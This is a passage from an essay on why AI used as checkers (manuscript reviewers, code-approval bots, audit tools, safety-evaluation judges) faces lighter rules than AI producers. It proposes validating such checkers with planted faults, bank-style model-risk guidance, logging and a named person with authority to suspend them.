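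An AI checker failed just as publicly in the US. In April 2025, officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. In the resulting lawsuits, Judge McMahon (2026) found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency had pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked whether each project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) without defining the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* that ChatGPT also flagged a museum's new heating and air-conditioning system.

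The comparison is imperfect, because the officials were looking for grants to cancel and also used keyword searches and the agency's own ratings. But the failures came to light very differently. A newspaper reported the errors in Deloitte's review seven weeks after the date on the review's cover. The grant recipients knew at once that they had lost their money, but not that a chatbot had helped choose which grants to cancel. The agency's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, testified that he hadn't known either. The government's first court record, of 27 documents, left out the use of AI. That use emerged only after the judge ordered the government to produce the rest, about 3,700 documents.

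Those errors were also false alarms, which gave the recipients a reason to sue that a missed fault wouldn't have given anyone.

Scandals don't reliably predict when rules appear, however, because regulators and funders don't always wait for a failure. In June 2023, NIH banned its reviewers from using AI to protect confidentiality, and the FRC wrote its first guidance on auditors' AI alongside its review of the largest firms. Visibility still affects how soon people learn about a failure.

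### Did existing duties reach producers first?

Laws and professional rules covered authors, copyright holders and manufacturers before language models existed. If institutions find it easiest to extend existing duties, rules for AI as a producer would come early and deal with authorship and responsibility. Rules for AI as a checker would come just as early wherever checkers already had duties.

This fits the four fields well. Springer Nature's first rule, in January 2023, concerned who could be an author. Software projects also began with rules for contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Projects give legal risk among their reasons. Copyright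 gives a project reason to ask where code came from, but no comparable reason to ask where an approval came from.

Reviewers of manuscripts and grant applications already had a duty of confidentiality, and most rules on their use of AI extend that duty. Auditors already had to gather enough evidence for their opinions, and the FRC's guidance builds on that requirement. In safety evaluations, the law places duties on the developer of the tested model. The AI judge is one of the developer's tools, so nobody has a separate duty for it.

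Existing duties therefore explain both what the rules for checkers cover and what they leave out. Human reviewers of papers or code never had to keep the share of errors they missed below a set level, so there was no such duty to extend to AI. Existing duties also explain the early bans on AI in peer review, which simple delay can't explain.

Courts can hold people responsible for an AI checker's verdicts too. In the grants case, the government argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". But the ruling relied on constitutional limits on the government's power, so an author whose paper a private journal rejects usually can't make the same claims. The ruling also doesn't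 set an accuracy standard for AI checkers.

### Do people treat a checker as a safeguard and forget its risks?

A team that adds an AI reviewer may record it as a control that reduces risk, without asking what happens when the reviewer is wrong. If this explains the gap, we would expect checkers to have lighter rules than producers, especially when an organisation installs the checker itself.

Code review fits the pattern of lighter rules for AI checkers, since teams can turn on Copilot's approvals without testing Copilot first. Aviation also has lighter rules for tools that check work than for tools that produce it, but its rules for checkers do account for what happens when a tool misses a fault.

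Peer review only partly follows the pattern of rules for AI producers coming first. Funders and journals saw reviewers' use of AI as a danger from the start. But some of those journals' publishers use AI to screen manuscripts, and few policies cover how accurate those systems must be.

Audit is the hardest case for this explanation. Auditors are safeguards, so if the explanation is right, audit firms should be lightly regulated, but they are among the most closely inspected businesses. One reason is that human auditors have failed badly. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Checkers can evidently lose their lenient treatment after a large enough public failure.

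Trust in safeguards doesn't predict which fields have rules, but it does help explain why audit firms largely stop questioning an approved AI tool once it is in use. The largest UK firms, which were overseen by a regulator, tested their AI tools but didn't formally monitor the tools' effect on audits afterwards.

### Is a checker too hard to measure?

Measuring a checker's accuracy requires an answer key that identifies the faulty items. If rules for checkers are missing because answer keys are hard to get, we would expect accuracy rules to be strictest where reliable answers are easiest to get.

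Peer review decisions are a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer, because the AI could disagree with a conference's decision and still be right. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

False alarms are easier to count in mathematics, because a mathematician can check a proposed counterexample, a case that contradicts a paper's claims. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports the results of a search for counterexamples. The search found problems requiring authors to rework a central claim in 5.95% of 656 papers posted before August 2026, and in 1.46% (two) of 137 papers from August and September. Some authors now run drafts through AI before posting them, which may have contributed to the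 fall. The miss rate remains unknown, because a paper may still be wrong when the search finds nothing.

An AI checker's judgments are easier to verify in software than in peer review or audit, because teams can run stricter tests or look for changes that developers later had to reverse. Yet audit has much more detailed guidance on testing AI checkers, which is nearly the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

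The lack of an answer key would also make it hard to set accuracy rules for producers. It may explain a smaller difference, that journals give authors more specific advice about accuracy than they give reviewers. An author can look up references one at a time, but measuring how often a checker misses faults takes many papers whose faults are already known.

### Do institutions need AI checkers too much to restrict them?

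Submissions to ICML almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, from 6,538 to 24,661, according to Kim and colleagues. ICLR is growing even faster. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) predicts more than 60,000 for 2027. Institutions under this pressure have good reason to want AI checkers to work.

Conferences have found more reviewers, but not enough experienced people to supervise them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) collects the numbers for two conferences:

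| Change from 2024 to 2025 | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | +60% | +38% |
| Reviewers | +105% | +50% |
| Area chairs | +32% | +19% |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 to 14.1 | 11.2 to 13.0 |

Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that submissions to AAAI's 2026 conference roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, while the programme committee tripled to 28,000. These counts don't show how experienced the new reviewers were, how many hours they worked, or whether AI caused the growth. Conference chairs told Chakravorti and colleagues that reviewers were overloaded long before generative AI, and one thought the overload now tempted people to use it.

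In software, review time has grown, but estimates vary widely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as it adopted AI. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversed changes and follow-up fixes showed no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

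Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a much larger figure from the software company Faros, a 441.5% rise in median review time as teams moved from low to high AI use. But the method in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) favours large changes, because it compares each team's quarters of lowest and highest AI use and includes only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use.

Meta responded to growing delays by automating review of low-risk code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the system reviewed more than 535,000 changes, with a median review time 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. Low-risk changes are probably quicker to review anyway, so automation may not account for the whole difference.

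If reviewing capacity shapes the rules, we would expect institutions to limit producers to protect reviewers' time and to loosen the rules for AI checkers. Both have happened. ICLR now allows each author at most 20 submissions, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25. For 2026, ICML warned that anyone submitting low-quality AI-generated papers could have all their submissions rejected. It also relaxed its ban on AI in reviewing. On GitHub, Copilot went from commenting on code to approving it.

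Capacity may not always have been the deciding reason. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Intro LLM Policy*, attributed ICML's two policies to researchers' divided opinions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. Some medical journals have kept their bans.

Safety evaluations can also require far more judgements than a small group of experts could make. Scoring Anthropic's 4,100 audit sessions on several dozen qualities, for example, takes more than 100,000. In financial auditing, the FRC wants firms to adopt AI but has also given them detailed guidance on testing it, so a regulator that wants AI checkers to work can still govern their use.

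### Does confidentiality keep outsiders from finding the problems?

The material that AI checks, such as manuscripts, private code, audit files and safety test transcripts, is often confidential. If this secrecy is why AI checkers have fewer rules than AI producers, fields where checks are public should have better evidence and stricter rules for checkers.

Rules for AI producers have better evidence behind them. ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can study them. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis that classed more than 15,000 of the 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, about a fifth, as fully AI-generated. Classifiers make mistakes, but outsiders couldn't attempt such an analysis at a journal that keeps its reviews private. Conferences also rarely disclose when they use AI to screen papers.

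But letting someone with authority see the checks seems to matter more than letting the public see them, which doesn't necessarily lead to stricter rules. Researchers have studied public GitHub projects in detail, yet few of those projects have rules on how accurate an AI reviewer must be. Audit files are confidential, but inspectors have the legal power to read them, and audit tools have more detailed guidance. In the grants case, too, the use of ChatGPT came out because a judge could order the government to hand over documents.

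### Is there a real lag at all?

AI checkers may have fewer rules simply because they came into wide use later. To test this, one can compare how long each role waited for a rule after people started using AI in it:

extra delay for checkers = (checker rule date − checker use date) − (producer rule date − producer use date)

The extra delay is how long a rule for checkers took minus how long a rule for producers took. Springer Nature's authorship rule came about two months after ChatGPT's release. NIH's ban on AI in reviewing came about two months after a news report described reviewers using it, so by those dates the extra delay is zero. But some reviewers had probably started using it before the report. If we count from ChatGPT's release for both rules, NIH took about seven months and the extra delay is about five months.

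Many publishers took longer than NIH to set AI rules for reviewers. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of review text at several computer science conferences, and Chakravorti and colleagues date those reviews to 2023–24. Most of the publishers in Mollaki's 2024 study still had no such rule. These publishers do seem to have lagged, though the gap had largely closed by 2026.

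Simple delay also predicts that rules start out absent and become stricter, but NIH began with a ban and ICML relaxed one.

In software, human review of AI agents' code sometimes caught up without a new rule. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents in their sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for code written by people. However, their conclusions about independent review depended on whether the person who assigned the task counted as a reviewer or as the author. By contrast, human review became less common at the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

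The argument against a lag is strongest for audit, where the FRC published guidance on generative AI before its inspectors had seen much of it in use. In safety evaluations, AI judges are already routine but no law specifically requires companies to validate them, so the argument is weakest there.

Settling the question would require four dates for each role in each field: when AI first took part in a substantial share of the work (10%, say), when the first binding rule appeared, when a rule first required someone to measure error rates, and when someone first faced a penalty. For reviewers, the date of substantial use is the hardest to find because many hide their use of AI. Publishers could estimate it by running a classifier on old reviews, and GitHub could find it in its own records. In most of these fields, no rule yet requires anyone to measure error rates for AI as either a producer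 or a checker, so neither role lags on that point.

Copilot's approvals are only three months old, too new to count as evidence of a lag. As a rough comparison, 78 of the top 100 medical journals had guidance on reviewers' use of AI about 20 months after ChatGPT's release. At that pace, most large software projects that accept Copilot's approvals would have rules for them by about May 2028. If few do by then, the newness of AI checkers will no longer be a good explanation for the lag.

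## What would it take to govern an AI checker properly?

An organisation would have to measure the checker's errors before relying on it, measure them again when something changes, and give someone the authority to stop it. US bank supervisors have recommended most of this for statistical models since 2011, although their current guidance leaves out generative AI. The tests are fairly easy to run, but finding test faults that resemble the real ones is harder.

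### How do banks check their models?

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, which payments are fraudulent and which borrowers won't repay. In 2011 the Federal Reserve explained how to manage the risk that such a model is wrong, in a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps four of the main ideas:

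- Validation: the bank tests the model, usually before first use, and compares its output with what actually happened.
- Effective challenge: experts criticise the model. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.
- A model inventory: the bank keeps a list of its models with enough information to understand their risks.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

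The guidance also recommends validating models that a bank buys, even if the vendor won't reveal the code.

These ideas would suit AI reviewers and judges, but SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a statistical model that looks for fraud, but not a language model that reviews the same payments. It is also unenforceable, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

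The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has already given its examiners a framework for both. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), was published on 4 November and uses the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it covers inventories, testing and when to suspend a system, but creates no enforceable standards. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes a guide for state examiners, with questions to ask, documents to request and tiers of risk.

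Canada's rules are broader. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and doesn't exclude generative AI. When the industry asked for a narrower definition, OSFI replied that it had kept this one "intentionally broad". Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) points out that the guideline applies to models a firm buys as well as its own.

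### How many planted errors does a test need?

A team can validate a checker by planting faults in sound work, as the AAAI conference did, and counting how many the checker misses. By the 3/n rule described earlier, the checker must catch all of about 300 planted faults before the team can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If it misses any, the upper limit on its miss rate rises quickly.

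| Planted faults | Missed | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 100 | 13 | 19.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent. Three hundred versions of the same mistake reveal little more than one does.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions.

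The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents a paper, while the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50. At ten errors a paper, a test with 300 errors would cost about $9 in GPT-5.5 fees. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, and the time people would need to confirm that each one really is an error would cost far more than the fees.

A test of an AI checker must also include sound work, to measure the checker's false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of three levels of severity in 30 papers and had AI systems review both the altered papers and clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the criticisms of clean copies were clearly false. When a checker is used as a gate, its false alarm rate is the share of sound papers it would reject, which this figure doesn't measure.

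*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker in two ways. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers they had helped to write, to find out what the checker missed. Planted mistakes can't show how many of a checker's reports about ordinary work are right, so people also examined all 316 mistakes the checker had reported in 60 published papers.

### When should a team test again?

A team should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the material changes, because any of them can change the result substantially. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. Giving the coding agent Claude Code detailed instructions instead of one sentence raised its rate from 29% to 61%, with the same model and tools.

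Detection rates also varied by subject. With the same detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of planted citation errors in astrophysics but 58% in machine learning, partly because general knowledge of the field was enough to spot more of the machine learning errors.

Guideline E-23 already works this way. It calls for a new review at regular intervals and whenever a firm modifies a model, the model's data changes significantly, or its performance crosses a set threshold. Once a team has built a test, running it again costs little more than the model fees. The team should keep the test private, because developers may later train models on anything it publishes.

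A team also needs to know when the model changes. Some of the model names Litvak used refer to whichever version the provider currently offers, and the two commercial tools showed no version number. A contract could require the vendor to give notice of each change and keep the old version available until the customer has tested the new one.

### When is a second check different enough?

Where shared errors could do serious harm, the second check should use a different model family or, better, a method that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The team should then measure how many planted faults get past both checks together.

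Litvak's results are more encouraging about combining models than the experiments on true and false claims described earlier. Running the same model three times caught no extra errors, but pooling the general-purpose models from three companies raised the number caught from 71 to 91. However, an error counts as caught if any model mentions it. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten papers, and someone would have to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

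Ordinary software can check some things, such as whether percentages add up or an equation follows from the one before, without a language model's judgement. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of numerical errors when it only read the paper and 91% when it ran as an agent that could execute code. For mathematical errors, the figure rose from 55% to 71%. There was no significant improvement on the machine learning papers.

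An AI checker has to be required to retrieve the papers a manuscript cites. Claude Code could download them but never did, and it caught 27% of the astrophysics citation errors. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve cited papers every time, caught 47%. Skepthical also used models from several companies, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference.

### What should a team record and report?

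A log should record each verdict and its reasons, the item checked, the date, the model and prompt versions, and whether anyone overruled the verdict. Without these records, a team that discovers a fault can't tell which other verdicts to recheck. Guideline E-23 provides a precedent for keeping a record of the checker itself, with its version, approved uses, known limitations, last and next review dates, and who reviewed and approved it. Logs cost little to store, but those containing manuscripts or private code need the same protection as the originals.

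People should also review a random sample of the items that the checker passed, without seeing its verdict. This takes more work than planting faults, but it can reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. It is also the closest equivalent to how banks compare a model's estimates with real outcomes.

Anyone who publishes a result that depends on an AI judge should report the judge's error rates beside it, with the number of labelled examples behind them. Lee and colleagues show how to include the uncertainty in those rates:

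variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·b(1 − b)/k + t²·a(1 − a)/j] / (a + b − 1)²

For a safety test, p is the share of n answers that the judge flags as unsafe, and t is the unsafe share after correcting for the judge's errors. The judge's sensitivity, a, is estimated from j answers labelled unsafe, and its specificity, b, from k answers labelled safe.

In the earlier example, a judge flagged 10% of 10,000 answers, and correcting for a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 gave a true rate of 6.25%. If people had labelled 200 unsafe and 200 safe answers to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 2.6% to 9.9%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling 40 unsafe and 360 safe answers instead would narrow the interval to between 3.4% and 9.1%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample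 first, then using it to decide how many more of each kind to label.

Comparing two models with an AI judge requires knowing the judge's error rates on each model's answers separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measures a judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better one look clearly worse.

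### What would this look like for a code gate?

Suppose a software team receives 1,000 changes a month, and about 40 are still faulty after the automated tests. At present, a person has to approve each change. The team wants an AI reviewer to give that approval instead, and it could proceed like this:

1. Set the limit. The team wants less than 1% of approved changes to be faulty. If the AI rejects 10% of sound changes and misses 20% of faulty ones, it approves 864 sound changes and 8 faulty ones, so 0.9% of approved changes are faulty. The team therefore sets the limit on the miss rate at 20%, or lower if its own engineers do better on the same faults.
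2. Build the test. The team puts 100 old bugs back into copies of its code, 25 from each of four types. One type is omissions, such as a missing permission check. It adds 100 sound changes that have caused no trouble in six months of use. At 15 minutes per bug, preparing the faulty changes takes 25 hours.
3. Run the test. At the average price in the Django experiment, 200 reviews cost about $13. The AI passes if it misses no more than 13 of the 100 bugs and rejects no more than 10 of the sound changes. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 20% has about a 5% chance of meeting the first condition, while one with a miss rate of 10% has an 88% chance. If the AI misses many bugs of one type, people keep approving the files where that type matters most.
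4. Keep watching. Each month the team plants 20 new bugs in copies that nobody can merge, and it suspends AI approvals if the reviewer misses eight or more. This would happen by chance in about 3% of months at a miss rate of 20%, but in 87% of months if the rate had risen to 50%. An engineer also reviews 50 approved changes without seeing the AI's comments.
5. Test again. The team repeats the full test when the vendor changes the model, when anyone edits the reviewer's instructions, or before the AI reviews a new kind of project. People approve changes until the AI passes.
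6. Decide who can stop it. Any engineer on duty can turn AI approvals off, which restores the old rule of one human approval. Only the head of security, who isn't responsible for meeting release dates, can turn them back on.

None of the nine settings in the Django experiment would likely have passed, because each missed at least 45% of the wrong patches.

### What are the objections?

Planted errors may not resemble real ones, which Litvak considers the most important limitation of this kind of test. Using old bugs helps, as does adding every newly discovered miss to the test. Litvak also suggests giving more weight to types of error that are common in real papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of one type and have found ten, there are probably about 100. This method can't estimate how common an error is if no system catches it. A checker that misses bugs a team already knows about isn't ready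 to replace anyone. Catching them is weaker evidence that it is ready, because it may still miss others.

Another objection is that models change too often for validation to keep up. Building the first test may take days, but rerunning it takes much less time, and people can approve urgent work in the meantime. SR 26-2 lets banks use a model before validation is complete in urgent cases, provided they warn users about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI checker could have a similar exception with a fixed end date. The objection is stronger when a vendor withdraws the old version immediately, because the team must then return to human review or rely on an untested checker.

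Small journals and volunteer projects may not have the resources to plant 300 errors. GitHub could instead measure Copilot's error rates once for each kind of code and publish them, and a publishers' association could do the same for manuscript screening. Each journal or project would then need only a small test of its own. For example, if the checker caught all 30 errors planted in such a test, that would support a claim that its miss rate is below 10%. A project that can't run even a small test can still use AI as an added check.

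Strict rules may also push people to hide their use of AI. In ICML's survey, more than a fifth of the reviewers who worked under the ban admitted breaking it. Individual reviewers also won't plant 300 errors to test a private chatbot, so whoever runs the review, such as the journal, software team or audit firm, should be responsible for validating the AI. A journal could give its reviewers a tested tool that logs how they use it. Some reviewers would still use their own chatbots, but they would have less reason to.

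### How much should depend on what the checker replaces?

An AI checker should face the strictest requirements when it replaces another check, because the errors it misses do less harm when it only adds to existing checks. The OCC (2026) similarly suggests that banks base controls on the consequences of failure, how much authority the AI has and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

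| Duty | Added check | Replacement check |
|---|---|---|
| Test before use | A small trial, mainly to count false alarms | A full test, with a miss rate no higher than that of the check it replaces |
| When the model, prompt or material changes | Repeat the small trial | Repeat the full test before the AI's approval counts again |
| Logs | Verdicts and versions | Verdicts, versions, reasons and who overruled them |
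| Finding misses | Record what the existing checks catch after the AI has passed an item | Plant faults regularly and have people review a random sample of passed items |
| Stopping it | Users can ignore it | A named person can suspend it, with another check ready to take over |

While the AI only supplements human review, the human reviewers reveal some of the faults it misses with little extra work. If they judge the work before they see the AI's verdict, comparing their results with the AI's also shows how many faults the two catch separately and together. A team can collect this evidence for several months before it decides whether to drop the human check.

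Any cut to the human check, such as requiring fewer approvals or giving reviewers less time for each change, should trigger the full test even if the AI stays the same. The person who approves the cut should have to see the test result first.
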